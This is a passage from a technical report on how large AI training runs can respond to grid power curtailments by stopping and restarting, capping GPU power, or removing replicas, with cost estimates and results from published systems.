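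**Compiling.** During the first step, many runs compile their training code into instructions optimized for the particular GPU and model. At Meta, the first step after a restart took several minutes, while a normal step took about 20 seconds. Some of that time went into preparing the data and the checkpoint software. Compilation can take far longer in other kinds of training. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a 128-GPU job that spent 30 minutes compiling, 15 minutes initializing the training program and 6 minutes waiting for machines. If the code and the number of GPUs haven't changed, a run can avoid much of the compiling by reusing stored results from last time.

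**Restoring the data position.** A restarted run has to find its place in the data and read the next few batches. This took 18.5 seconds in ByteDance's language-model job and more than five minutes for the model that also handled images. On Lablup's cluster, it once took over eight hours because 60 machines flooded the storage with small, scattered reads. Engineers cut the time to under eight minutes by dividing the data files among the GPUs and changing the storage settings. The problem had not appeared in tests with two to four machines.

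**Replaying lost steps.** This stage is necessary only if the run stopped without time to save.

Communication setup is the stage whose duration grows most clearly with the number of chips. Launching and installing software also take longer on large runs, mainly because of slow machines and overloaded servers. Salpekar and colleagues found that the total time to start PyTorch (the usual training software), run health checks and load the checkpoint did not grow significantly. Loading a checkpoint need not take longer on more GPUs, since each GPU may have a smaller share to load.

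The stages that Li and colleagues timed, from process launch onward, add up to about four and a half minutes for the 11,520-GPU language-model job and 16 minutes for the model that handled images. Salpekar and colleagues report up to ten minutes for a full recovery at about 100,000 GPUs, after considerable work to speed it up. These times are for restarts that succeed. On Lablup's cluster, only 13 of the 104 manually started sessions reached training. Automatic retries restored training in four of 12 sequences, three of them after a single retry. Another sequence failed 30 times in a row. Many of these attempts followed a fault that nobody had yet fixed, so a healthy run stopped on purpose should restart more reliably, but the first attempt may still fail.

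### How much faster a restart can be

Zhao and colleagues timed recovery from a failure on 128 consumer GPUs, using an existing checkpoint system and then their own, FFTrainer. The times are in seconds:

| Stage | Existing system | FFTrainer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 15 | 6 |
| Creating containers | 392 | 7 |
| Installing software | 421 | 0 |
| Restoring connections and state | 166 | 16 |
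| **Total** | **994** | **29** |

More than four-fifths of the original time went into creating containers and installing software. FFTrainer avoids this by putting all the software in one image and copying it to every available machine before training begins. In a planned stop, operators can avoid it more simply by leaving the containers in place. They also have no failure to detect, so even the slower system would need only the 166 seconds for connections and state.

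FFTrainer shortens that last stage by opening only the few connections that each GPU needs. It also lets a GPU load its part of the model while those connections are forming. With ordinary software the GPU has to wait, because which part it loads depends on a number that the network hasn't yet assigned. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of GPUs from 16 to 128, the last stage grew from 71 to 166 seconds in the existing system and from 13 to 16 seconds in FFTrainer. They have not tested it at the scale of the example run.

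*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids restarting most of the job. It copies each GPU's optimizer state to another machine's memory at every step. If a machine fails, the healthy processes pause at a step boundary while a spare takes its place. All the machines then rebuild their communication groups, and the spare gets the weights and optimizer state from the others. The run repeats at most one step. Recovery took 17.1 seconds on 32 GPUs and 29.8 seconds on 512, and hardly changed with model size. Rebuilding the communication groups took most of that time.

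An ordinary restart from a checkpoint took 150 seconds on average in PHOENIX's tests, plus the time to repeat lost steps. The two methods were compared on a 2.4-day training job on 64 machines, with failure times drawn at random based on Meta's published failure rates. Two failures occurred, 18 and 2,366 steps after a checkpoint. PHOENIX recovered in 32.6 and 29.8 seconds. The ordinary method took 150 seconds each time and, at 2.08 seconds per step, about another 37 seconds to repeat the 18 steps and 82 minutes to repeat the 2,366.

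Xie and colleagues report that PHOENIX was 18.8 times faster overall, although their figures for steps and restarts imply a factor of more than 80. Either way, most of the difference comes from the replay, which was long because the job saved only every 5,000 steps, or nearly three hours. With two failures in 2.4 days and 8.9 seconds per save, the Young/Daly formula gives a save interval of about 650 steps. A planned stop has no replay, so the relevant comparison is about 30 seconds with PHOENIX against 150 without it.

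PHOENIX relies on the healthy machines keeping their processes and memory, so it can't bring back a run that was powered off completely. It would be more useful for a run paused in place. If one machine failed during the pause, the operator could swap in a spare instead of restarting everything.

### What a planned stop costs

During a planned stop, every chip in the run is unproductive while the run saves, while it holds at reduced power, and while it restarts. With N chips, the cost in chip time is

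C = N × (s + h + r)

where s is the time that saving halts training, h is the hold and r is the restart time. There is no term for lost work, because the run saves just before it stops. For the example run, N is 55,000 and s is ten seconds, so each minute of stoppage costs about 917 GPU-hours.

| Hold | Restart time | Total cost | Share due to saving and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 11,200 GPU-hours | 18% |
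| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 27,700 GPU-hours | 67% |
| 1 hour | 2 minutes | 57,000 GPU-hours | 3% |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 73,500 GPU-hours | 25% |
| 3 hours | 2 minutes | 167,000 GPU-hours | 1% |
| 3 hours | 20 minutes | 183,500 GPU-hours | 10% |

When a hold is shorter than the save and restart combined, the run loses more time to saving and restarting than to the hold. With a 20-minute restart, a ten-minute curtailment stops training for half an hour. The restart time matters much less in a three-hour event, because the run loses 165,000 GPU-hours to the hold whatever the operator does.

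Two minutes would be a very good restart time for a run of this size after unloading, since setting up the communication groups alone might take 90 seconds. A run that pauses in place restarts in seconds, so even a ten-minute event loses little more than the 9,200 GPU-hours of the pause itself.

Unloading is therefore hard to justify as a way to save power. Vadari calculates when it is worth unloading an idle model by comparing the energy needed to reload it with the power saved in the meantime. The same comparison works here. If the site draws about 40 MW during a 20-minute restart, the restart uses about 13 MWh. Unloading saves about 5 MW, so the hold would have to last almost three hours to save as much electricity as the restart uses, and the restart would still use up 18,000 GPU-hours. An operator might unload anyway to repair machines, or power off because the grid operator requires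 the site's load to fall almost to zero.

In the cost formula, the restart begins when the hold ends, but it can begin earlier if the site stays below its power limit. Loading a model takes little power. When Vadari loaded a small language model onto an H100, the GPU spent 22 of the 30 seconds at its bare idle draw and never went above 124 watts. A site with a limit of 75 MW could probably complete most of a restart during the hold and run the first step afterward. For a one-hour hold and a 20-minute restart, this would save up to 18,000 GPU-hours. Only half of that restart could fit into a ten-minute hold.

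To do this, the operator has to know when the event will end. The operator would also have to run full-load health checks on small groups of GPUs at a time, or postpone them. Limits on how fast the site may increase its load again could further delay full-speed training.

Even without grid curtailments, the operator of a run as large as the example has a strong reason to make restarts fast. The run fails about once per hour of training, so 20-minute restarts would take up a quarter of its time, compared with about 3 percent for two-minute restarts. Smaller runs fail less often, so their operators may have tolerated slow restarts, which make even short curtailments lose a lot of training time.

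Even with a fast restart, a full stop removes more load than grid operators ask for in most requests. Pausing the example run in place cuts its draw by roughly 60 MW. If the grid operator can use all of that, the run loses about 900 GPU-hours of training for each megawatt-hour of reduction. If the operator wants only 25 MW, the run still stops completely, and the loss rises to 2,200 GPU-hours for each megawatt-hour requested.

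## Slowing the whole run with power caps

A power cap can match a request for a modest power reduction more closely than a full stop can, because every GPU keeps working. When the reduction is small, the run's speed falls by a smaller percentage than its GPU power. The GPUs still process the same batches in the same order, so the cap slows training without changing its result.

### Why power falls faster than speed

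A chip's transistors use energy each time they switch. The power that goes into switching, called dynamic power, is

P = αV²f

where α reflects how much of the chip switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. The chip also uses static power, which *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) attributes mainly to current leaking through the transistors.

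At a lower frequency each transistor has more time to switch, so the chip can also run at a lower voltage. *GreenLLM* (2025) gives the usual approximation that power falls with the cube of frequency if voltage falls in proportion to frequency. Lowering the clock by 10 percent would then cut dynamic power by 27 percent, since 0.9³ is 0.73.

Real GPUs follow this rule only near their top speed. According to *Joule is FLOP* (2026), the voltage of a modern GPU rises steeply near its maximum frequency but is almost flat at low clocks. Where the voltage is flat, lowering the clock by 10 percent cuts dynamic power by only 10 percent. The first watts a cap removes therefore slow the GPU only a little, and later ones slow it more.

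Speed also falls less than the clock frequency does, because only part of a training step depends on the clock of the GPU's computing cores. Multiplying large matrices is usually compute-bound, which means that the cores set the pace. Other operations are memory-bound or communication-bound, and the cores spend much of their time waiting for data from the GPU's memory or from the network. If C is the compute-bound time at the normal frequency f₀, and W is the time spent waiting for memory and the network, the length of a step is roughly

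T = C × (f₀/f) + W

Suppose C is 1.2 seconds and W is 0.8 seconds. With a 10 percent lower clock, the two-second step takes 2.13 seconds, so the run slows by about 6 percent.

Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, measured how power caps affect a memory-bound test and matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The memory clock stayed the same at every limit they tried, from 200 watts up to the chips' TDP of 700. In the memory-bound test, the H100 kept its full memory bandwidth even at 200 watts, while the H200, whose faster memory needs more power, lost bandwidth at 300 watts and below. In matrix multiplication, each additional 100 watts between 500 and 700 raised performance by about 10 percent, so going from 700 watts down to 500 reduces power by 29 percent and speed by about 17 percent.

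Operations that a cap barely slows also contribute little to the reduction in power. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains that a cap has no effect while a GPU draws less than the limit. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for the first 1.5 seconds of each step and 400 watts for the last half second, while it exchanges gradients. A cap of 750 watts is 25 percent below its peak but lowers its average draw by only about 21 percent. An operator can instead lock the clock at a lower frequency, which slows the cores regardless of how much power the GPU is drawing.

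A very low cap may not hold at all. In the memory-bound test, H200s with a limit of 200 watts still drew about 250.

### How much speed a cap costs

Ardestani and colleagues estimated the effect of power caps on Meta's GB200 GPUs. The performance figures below come from a simulation of large training runs. The memory bandwidth figures are empirical, and the power reductions are the differences between the power limits.

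| GPU power limit | Reduction in limit | Loss of training performance (simulated) | Loss of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | – | – | – |
| 1,000 W | 16.7% | 5% | None |
| 900 W | 25% | 12% | Not reported |
| 800 W | 33% | Not reported | 15% |

Cutting the first 200 watts lowers performance by 5 percentage points, and cutting the next 100 watts lowers it by another 7. Each watt cut in the second range lowers performance nearly three times as much as each watt cut in the first.

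After the site opened, Meta raised the limit from 960 to 1,020 watts, and Ardestani and colleagues report that performance rose by 2 to 3 percent. This result supports this part of the curve, although interpolating between the simulated points gives 3.6 percent. The real GPUs may therefore be slightly less sensitive to power in this range than the simulated ones.

Measurements on the H200 are less encouraging. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) did 131 training runs at Emerald AI on up to 32 H200s, with power limits from 200 to 700 watts. For each job, they divided the percentage reduction in GPU power by the percentage loss of speed, then averaged this ratio over the limits they tried. A ratio of 1 means speed falls by the same percentage as power, and a higher ratio means the job loses less speed for the same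 power reduction.

Every job had a ratio above 1, but many were only slightly above it. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their weights for every token (a short piece of text). Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Their median was 1.43 in pretraining, the main stage of training, and 2.10 in fine-tuning on new data. Colangelo and colleagues attribute the differences to memory. A cap slows the cores but not the memory, so jobs that depend more on memory slow down less.

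Meta's figures from simulated mixture-of-experts pretraining imply ratios of 3.3 at 1,000 watts and 2.1 at 900, well above the H200 results. Part of the gap arises because the H200 averages include caps as low as 200 watts. The chips also differ, and Meta's much larger runs may spend more time on communication. A 25 percent cut in GPU power may therefore slow some runs by more than the 12 percent in Meta's simulation.

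How much a power cap slows training also depends on the limit the GPUs already run at. Meta permanently lowered its limits to fit more GPUs into the same power budget. It calculated that a site full of GPUs at 1,000 watts each would do 9 percent more training than one with fewer GPUs at 1,200 watts. Such a site has already made the power cuts that slow training least, so any further cut the grid operator requests will slow training more per watt saved.

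The example run is in the same position. Its GPUs draw about 1,000 watts each, so a 25 percent cut takes them to 750 watts. If performance keeps falling at the rate Meta simulated between 1,000 and 900 watts, the run slows by 18 percent, or by more if the curve continues to steepen. The H200 medians for pretraining and dense models suggest a similar slowdown of 17 to 20 percent.

Lowering a power cap far enough can slow GPUs abruptly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a test in which NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs processed inference requests one at a time. They lost no speed at a limit of 400 watts, but at 300 watts their throughput fell by a factor of 3.1. The threshold may differ for training, but an operator should test a deep cap before promising it to a utility.

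Adjusting other settings along with the power limit can reduce the performance loss. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes settings for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips that also change the memory clock and the power states of the links between GPUs. These settings saved up to 15 percent of energy while important applications kept more than 97 percent of their performance. A site operator can apply them to all the machines in a job from outside the job's software, for instance when a utility asks for a reduction in power use.

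### The limit at the meter

If a share g of a site's power rises and falls with GPU power and the rest stays fixed, then cutting the site's power by a fraction s requires a GPU cut of

c = s / g

If GPUs are 70 percent of the load, cutting site power by 25 percent requires cutting GPU power by 25/0.7, or about 36 percent. A GPU that starts at 1,200 watts must drop to 771 watts, which is below the point at which the GB200 loses 15 percent of its memory bandwidth. One that starts at 1,000 watts must drop to 643. Both caps are far below the range where reducing power has little effect on performance.

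Seventy percent is about right for one of Meta's racks but too high for a whole site. NVIDIA's published power budget for a 100 MW site leaves only 60 MW for the AI load, and the GPUs are only part of that load. Facility overhead takes 20 MW, losses in the racks take 10 MW, and the last 10 MW is unavailable because of failures, restarts and checkpointing.

Some of the other equipment does draw less power when the GPUs slow down. If a third of the 45 MW that the example run uses outside its GPUs falls in proportion to GPU power, then 70 MW of the site's 100 MW responds to the cap. Cutting site power by 25 MW again requires cutting GPU power by about 36 percent. At the H200 medians of 1.27 and 1.43, that would slow the run by 25 to 28 percent. The cap then loses its advantage, because training speed falls by at least as large a percentage as site power.

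The energy used per step also depends on the equipment whose power the cap doesn't reduce. Suppose a cap cuts GPU power by 25 percent and the other 45 MW stays fixed, so the site draws about 86 MW. Each step then uses 54.5 kWh instead of 55.6 if the run slows by 12 percent, but 58.4 kWh if it slows by 18 percent. The GPUs use less energy per step in both cases, but the rest of the site draws its 45 MW for longer.

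### Why the cuts should be even

If GPU i receives pᵢ watts and runs at speed f(pᵢ), a synchronous run's speed is the smallest f(pᵢ). When the GPUs are identical and total power is fixed, the run is fastest if each GPU gets the same share, because any other division leaves at least one GPU below the average and makes it a straggler. To cut a run's power by P watts, Ardestani and colleagues therefore recommend taking P/N from each of its N GPUs instead of P/Q from a smaller group of Q.

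Suppose the example run has to cut its power by 5.5 MW. If every GPU takes an equal share, each loses 100 watts. Going from 1,000 watts to 900 reduces speed by about 7 percent on Meta's curve. If a quarter of the GPUs take the whole cut, each of them loses 400 watts. At the H200 ratios, they slow by about 30 percent, and so does the whole run.

The uneven cut lowers the site's draw by more than the 5.5 MW the operator wanted, because GPUs draw less power while they wait. But the extra reduction comes from 41,250 GPUs waiting when they could have been training. Ardestani and colleagues observed this effect at Meta when they lowered the power limit of one server in a training job and the rest of the job drew less power too.

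In the ByteDance traces, Lin and colleagues found that stragglers wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours. Some large jobs took more than three times as long as they should have, and in each of them fewer than 3 percent of the workers caused the delay. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on thousands of GPUs at Amazon in which finding and removing slow machines, along with other health monitoring, shortened the average step from 17 seconds to 10.

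However, GPUs given equal power don't always run at equal speed, because they differ slightly in manufacture and some sit in warmer places. Liu and colleagues report that a GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz while one at 77°C ran at 1.38. The aim is for every GPU to finish at the same time, so a hot GPU may need more power.

Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, tested this on servers with eight AMD GPUs. Their software found the GPUs that regularly finished late and gave them some of the faster GPUs' power allowance. Training became about 3 percent faster without using more power. Lowering only the fast GPUs' caps instead saved 4 percent of the power with almost no loss of speed. The best division of power stayed similar when the model or the overall cap changed, so an operator could work it out before a curtailment. Kurzynski and colleagues haven't yet tested the method across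 many servers, where it would have to find the slowest of thousands of GPUs.

A site that runs several independent jobs should cut power evenly within each job but by different amounts across jobs. Colangelo and colleagues simulated sites that ran 100 jobs and had to cut GPU power by 30 percent. A proportional cut resulted in less training than the best possible division of the cut, and taking more power from the jobs that tolerate caps well closed 63 percent of that gap. This doesn't help a site with a single large run.

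### How Meta's Dimmer controls power

Meta built a controller called Dimmer to keep its switchboards and panels within their limits. A controller for curtailment would need most of the same functions. Dimmer works in a loop:

1. It records the power passing through each switchboard or panel every second and averages the readings over seven seconds.
2. When the average approaches 97 percent of the device's limit, it calculates how many watts it has to take back.
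3. It looks first at the servers with the lowest-priority jobs. Large training runs have the highest priority, because slowing a few of their GPUs would hold back thousands of others.
4. It subtracts the required reduction from what that group of servers is drawing and divides the remainder among the group's GPUs, which all receive the same new limit. The limit can't go below a fixed minimum. If this doesn't free enough power, Dimmer moves on to the next group.
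5. When a timer runs out and the device is no longer overloaded, it restores the normal limits.

Averaging over seven seconds prevents Dimmer from reacting to brief spikes. This is safe because a main switchboard can carry 20 percent more than its rated power for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips. In the example run, the seven-second window covers three and a half steps, so the average mostly hides the rise and fall in power within each step. If steps took 20 seconds, the whole window could fall within the computing part of one step, and its average would be higher than the run's true average.

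Ardestani and colleagues tested Dimmer by artificially lowering one device's power limit by 22 percent. At the same moment, they started a one-minute, power-intensive, high-priority job on some of the servers that the device supplied. Dimmer reduced the power limits of the GPUs in the low-priority jobs to the minimum, but the average power of the servers running those jobs fell by only about 7 percent. The GPUs stayed at the minimum limit for six minutes after the high-priority job ended, and then returned to 1,020 watts.

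The test shows that the controller reacts correctly to an overload and recovers afterward. It doesn't show that Meta could cut a site's power by 22 percent, since the low-priority servers' power fell by much less than that even at their minimum limit. The slow recovery wastes some training after a one-minute overload but would hardly matter after a three-hour curtailment.

Most of Dimmer's delay comes from measurement. Reading the power sensors typically takes about a second, with rare delays of up to 4.5 seconds. The calculation takes a few milliseconds, and the servers receive and apply new limits in less than a second. Dimmer should usually respond to a sustained overload within about ten seconds, including the time for the average to rise.

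A grid request could take effect sooner, because the controller would have the target without waiting for an average. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* also reports that the overhead of changing caps was negligible in the Phoenix trial. Capping is easily fast enough for a program that gives ten minutes' notice, but probably too slow for the Texas program that requires the full reduction within a quarter of a second.

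Dimmer also has a fail-safe. Its controller regularly signals to each server that it is still working, and a server that stops receiving the signal switches to a preset power limit that is safe for the whole site. But a limit that protects the circuit breakers may still be higher than the curtailment limit the operator promised the grid, so a controller failure during an event could raise the site's power. The operator could avoid this by lowering the preset on every server before the event begins.

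### Capping, resizing or stopping

Suppose the example run has to cut its GPU power by 25 percent, from 55 MW to about 41 MW, for three hours. The table gives the lost progress in hours of full-speed training.

| Response | GPU power during the event | Progress lost | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap every GPU | 41 MW | 0.36 hours at Meta's 12% loss, or about 0.55 hours at 18% | Almost none |
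| Remove a quarter of the replicas | 41 MW if the removed GPUs are off | 0.75 hours | Two reconfigurations |
| Full stop, paused in place | 11.5 MW | 3 hours | Saving and restarting |

The 0.36-hour loss applies to GPUs that start at 1,200 watts. The example run's GPUs start at about 1,000 watts, so 0.55 hours is the better estimate. The capped run therefore loses about 30,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for removing a quarter of the replicas and, by the formula for a planned stop, at least 165,000 for stopping.

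Removing replicas loses somewhat more progress in practice. The example run has ten replicas, so it can't remove exactly a quarter of them. Removed GPUs also draw about 123 watts each if their servers stay on. The run would have to remove three replicas to save enough power, and it would lose 0.9 hours of progress plus the time to reconfigure at the start and end of the event.

A cap is therefore the right choice for a small reduction in power. It is also the easiest response when an event is short or its end is uncertain, because the operator can raise the limits within seconds and has nothing to restart. It suits a run that depends heavily on memory, if the GPUs draw enough power for the cap to take effect.

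Power capping loses its advantage over switching off replicas as the cut gets deeper. Reducing power at the meter by 25 MW requires cutting GPU power by about 36 percent, which would lose 0.75 to 0.84 hours of progress over three hours at the H200 ratios. Switching off the servers of three replicas would also save roughly 25 MW, because their processors and switch chips would stop drawing power along with their GPUs. That would lose 0.9 hours of progress plus the time for reconfiguration. These losses are close enough that the operator would have to measure both on the actual run.

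For a 50 MW reduction, a cap would have to cut the GPUs' power by about 71 percent, which is probably impossible in practice. Switching off six replicas could achieve this reduction and leave the run with about 40 percent of its speed. Removing replicas is the right choice for a cut this large if the software can do it reliably and the event is long enough to justify two reconfigurations. Each replica accounts for about 8 MW, and if removing whole replicas falls short of the target, a light cap on the remaining GPUs can make up the difference.

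Stopping the run completely is the right choice when the site has to shed most or all of its load, or when a power cap can't reduce the load enough and the software can't remove replicas.

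## Removing chips from a run without stopping it

Resizing means changing the number of chips a run uses while it continues. An operator would mainly want it for power reductions too large for a power cap. For smaller reductions, a light cap would slow the run less, because removing chips reduces speed roughly in proportion to the number removed.

Restarting a run on fewer machines also shrinks it, but all the chips stop training during the change. One of the controls in the Phoenix trial reduced the number of GPUs assigned to a job. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* reports that a training job had to save a checkpoint before each such change, so this was a restart. In *LiveR*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed an ordinary restart on 32 GPUs at 127 seconds, including 55 seconds loading the checkpoint and 70 seconds rebuilding connections and warming up.

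Xie and colleagues built a system that replaces a failed machine with a spare while keeping the job's other processes alive, but the run ends up with as many chips as before, so it draws as much power.

### Why the replica is the usual unit

Within a replica, each chip does part of the work that the others depend on, so losing one chip normally stops the whole replica. The only regular exchange between replicas is the averaging of gradients, which seven replicas can do as easily as ten. The remaining chips must also hold a full copy of the model. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* explains that Meta used to spread a single copy across the entire job, which left no other copy to use when chips were lost. Meta switched to groups of chips that each hold a full copy.

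*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical replica size of 128 to 2,000 GPUs, but the replicas in Meta's largest test had 8,192. The table shows two plausible ways to divide the example run into replicas.

| | 10 replicas of 5,500 GPUs | 55 replicas of 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power per replica | 5.5 MW | 1 MW |
| Share of the site's 100 MW | 10 MW | 1.8 MW |
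| Saving if its servers shut down | About 8 MW | About 1.5 MW |
| Saving if it pauses in place | About 6 MW | About 1.1 MW |
| Replicas to shut down for a 10 MW cut | 2 (20% of the run) | 7 (13% of the run) |

Small replicas let an operator match a request more closely, but each one has to hold the entire model. A trillion-parameter model takes up 14 GB per GPU in a replica of 1,000 GPUs, but 2.5 GB in a replica of 5,500. Salpekar and colleagues wanted many small replicas at Meta but ran short of memory. They settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the optimizer state to the host computers. A GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte from there.

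Some methods can remove only part of a replica. Arfeen and colleagues let a group of 32 GPUs that share the work within each layer continue with 30. That replica takes seven samples per step instead of eight, so it finishes on time. In their simulation of 32,000 GPUs, dropping every replica with a failed GPU reduced throughput by up to 12 percent, while keeping those replicas running with fewer GPUs reduced it by 3 percent. The job still has to restart to adopt the new layout, so this method doesn't strictly resize a running job.

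The method is also less useful for curtailment than for failures. Failures occur in scattered chips, and each failure idles thousands of healthy ones. An operator shedding load can instead choose to switch off complete replicas.

### What has to change when replicas leave

If three of the example run's ten replicas leave, the other seven first have to agree on which replicas are still taking part. PyTorch's *torchft*, an open-source library for keeping a run going when part of it fails, uses a small coordinating program called the Lighthouse for this. *Resilient Large-Scale Training* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Lighthouse tracks which replicas are present and which step each has reached. The operator sets a minimum number of replicas, below which training doesn't proceed, so a site that plans to remove three of ten has to set the minimum at seven or lower.

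Reaching agreement can be slow in a large run. An early version of Meta's coordination software took nine seconds with 100,000 GPUs, almost half the length of a normal step at that scale. Engineers found the problem by emulating the run on ordinary processors and cut the delay to 0.7 seconds.

The communication groups have to change too, and rebuilding them all through NCCL can take minutes in a large run. Salpekar and colleagues avoid this by keeping the groups inside each replica and replacing only the all-reduce between replicas. In their version, the host processors manage the connections and the GPUs move the data. It can drop or add a replica in a few seconds, and in tests it was about as fast as NCCL. *ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) edits the existing groups and keeps the connections that are still valid. On 96 Huawei chips this took less than a second, up to 82 times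 faster than a full rebuild.

If every replica has a complete optimizer state, no data needs to move when some replicas leave. But many runs save memory by dividing the optimizer state among the replicas, even when each has its own copy of the weights. The pieces must then be redistributed, which is called resharding. In the example run, the 32-bit weights and the two running averages come to 12 TB, of which three departing replicas would hold 3.6 TB. Spread over the remaining 38,500 GPUs, that is only about 94 MB each. The departing chips can send this data if they have a few seconds' notice, but not after a sudden failure, so Kang and colleagues copy the optimizer state to other machines' memory at every step.

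Resharding is harder if the layout inside the replicas changes as well. A matrix split across four GPUs may now have to be split across eight, and the software must work out which piece of each old slice belongs in each new one. *DynaTrain* (2026) does this by giving every part of the training state a position in one common coordinate system, from which it can calculate any layout. It changed the layout of a 70-billion-parameter model in under two seconds and that of a 235-billion-parameter model in 4.36 seconds. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also sends the state from GPU to GPU without writing it to storage, and keeps as much of it in place as possible.

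The training system also needs a rule for the data that the departing replicas would have read. At Meta, a replica keeps its own place in the data and resumes there when it returns, so the run uses each batch exactly once. This works for outages of a few minutes, but after a three-hour curtailment, the three replicas removed from the example run would be 5,400 steps behind the others and would still have data left when the rest had finished. Giving their unread data to the remaining replicas avoids this.

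### A smaller batch or a longer step

With three of ten replicas gone, the run can process 30 percent less data in each step or give each remaining replica more work.

A smaller batch makes the gradient noisier because it averages over fewer examples. The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so a 30 percent smaller batch raises it by about 20 percent. The software must divide the sum of the gradients by seven instead of ten, or every gradient will be 30 percent too small.

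Noisier gradients usually require a lower learning rate, so that each step changes the weights less. One rule lowers the rate in proportion to the number of replicas, here by 30 percent. Another lowers it in proportion to the square root of that number, here by 16 percent. The schedule also needs attention, because runs commonly reduce the learning rate as the step count rises. A run with smaller batches therefore reaches the low rates after processing less data than planned.

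Salpekar and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeatedly removing replicas while training models on 256 GPUs. The models had three billion active parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest case, three replicas at a time were missing for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more while replicas were missing but returned to the level of an undisturbed run, and the final models were not distinguishably worse. The square-root rule smoothed the fluctuations and generally did better than the proportional rule.

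A three-hour event would last 5,400 steps in the example run, a little longer than the outages in this test. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that results from 256 GPUs may not hold at 100,000, although developers routinely choose settings at small scale because repeated full-size experiments are too expensive.

Arfeen and colleagues instead treat the batch size as fixed. They say a run that drops replicas must keep spares ready or pause until enough chips return. A 32,000-GPU run whose GPUs work in groups of 64 would need about 2,500 spares. The Meta results suggest that learning doesn't require a fixed batch size, at least when the change is temporary. A developer might still insist on one to keep a curtailment from complicating the diagnosis of later problems.

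Gradient accumulation keeps the batch constant without spares. Each replica processes several microbatches and adds up their gradients before taking part in the all-reduce. If a batch has 70 microbatches, ten replicas process seven each. When three replicas are removed, the remaining seven process ten each, and the averaged gradient stays the same apart from rounding and any randomness in the training.

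This makes each step longer. If 1.6 seconds of the two-second step was computing and 0.4 was communication, the computing now takes 2.29 seconds and the whole step 2.69, so the run keeps 74 percent of its speed. That is slightly better than the 70 percent it would keep with smaller batches, because it exchanges gradients less often for the same amount of data. The advantage shrinks if the work doesn't divide evenly. With 80 microbatches, some of the seven replicas process 12 and the others 11. The others wait for the slower ones, and the speed falls to 71 percent.

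Kang and colleagues enlarge the microbatches instead of adding more. If three chips were processing two samples each and one leaves, the other two process three each. Larger microbatches take more memory and slow down the affected stage of the pipeline, so their system moves some layers to other stages and raises the clock speed of chips that still lag. Higher clock speeds use more power, so during a curtailment the increase would have to fit within the site's power limit. The system also reassigns the streams of random numbers used in training, which brought the results 78 percent closer to those of an undisturbed run.

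An older Microsoft system, *Singularity* (2022), keeps the number of worker processes constant and makes them take turns on fewer GPUs. With half the GPUs, each step takes twice as long, plus an overhead of less than 3 percent for most models. Moving from 16 GPUs to 8 took 31 to 69 seconds for four small models.

### What happened in large runs

In the largest published experiment, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta trained a model with several trillion parameters on 98,304 H100s, divided into 12 replicas across four buildings, and then killed one replica. The other 11 stalled for about three minutes and then continued at the same speed per GPU as before.

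A planned removal could avoid most of those three minutes. The software waited 60 seconds before treating the replica as failed, then took about 20 seconds to repeat the interrupted step. A system that prevents abrupt changes in power reacted to the stall and added 45 seconds, and a bug added another 45. Rebuilding the all-reduce took only a few seconds. An operator who removes a healthy replica between steps has no failure to detect and no step to repeat, so the stall should be much shorter, though Meta didn't test this.

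Google has used resizing throughout the training of a major model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the run used several pods of 8,960 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in more than one data center. When hardware failed, which happened several times an hour, the run dropped the affected "slice" of chips and continued without it. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), slices range from 64 chips, which fit in one rack, to about 2,048.

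Each change took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the run had to wait for replacement machines. Throughput stayed at about 97 percent while a slice was missing, which suggests a slice was around 3 percent of the run. In the example run, 3 percent would be 3 MW.

The Gemini run spent 93.4 percent of its time computing. About half of the remaining time went to these changes and the other half to rare cases in which they failed. Those failures would matter to a grid operator because a failed attempt to remove a few replicas can stop the entire run and shed far more load than requested.

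Smaller tests have mostly used torchft. Hou and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 32 AMD GPUs. One group of GPUs continued alone after the other failed, and the failed group later reloaded the model from it in 0.56 seconds. PyTorch describes a similar setup with four replicas, and Oracle has published one for its commercial cloud.

| System | Scale of test | Why the chips changed | Interruption |
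|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,304 GPUs | Simulated failure | About 3 minutes to leave, 100 seconds to rejoin |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Real failures | Tens of seconds |
| Kang and colleagues | 96 Huawei chips | Failures | Under 1 second for communication groups alone |
| Liu and colleagues | 32 GPUs | Changes announced in advance | Seconds |

Liu and colleagues' system, LiveR, is the closest fit for a planned curtailment because it handles changes announced in advance, such as a cloud provider reclaiming cheap machines with two minutes' notice. While the run continues in its old layout, LiveR builds the communication groups for the new one. It then streams the model across in small pieces, so that no GPU needs room for a second copy, and switches over between two steps. The interruption was 14 to 23 times shorter than with a restart. If the notice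 is too short to finish the switch, the run falls back on its last checkpoint.

### Few tests of deliberate load shedding

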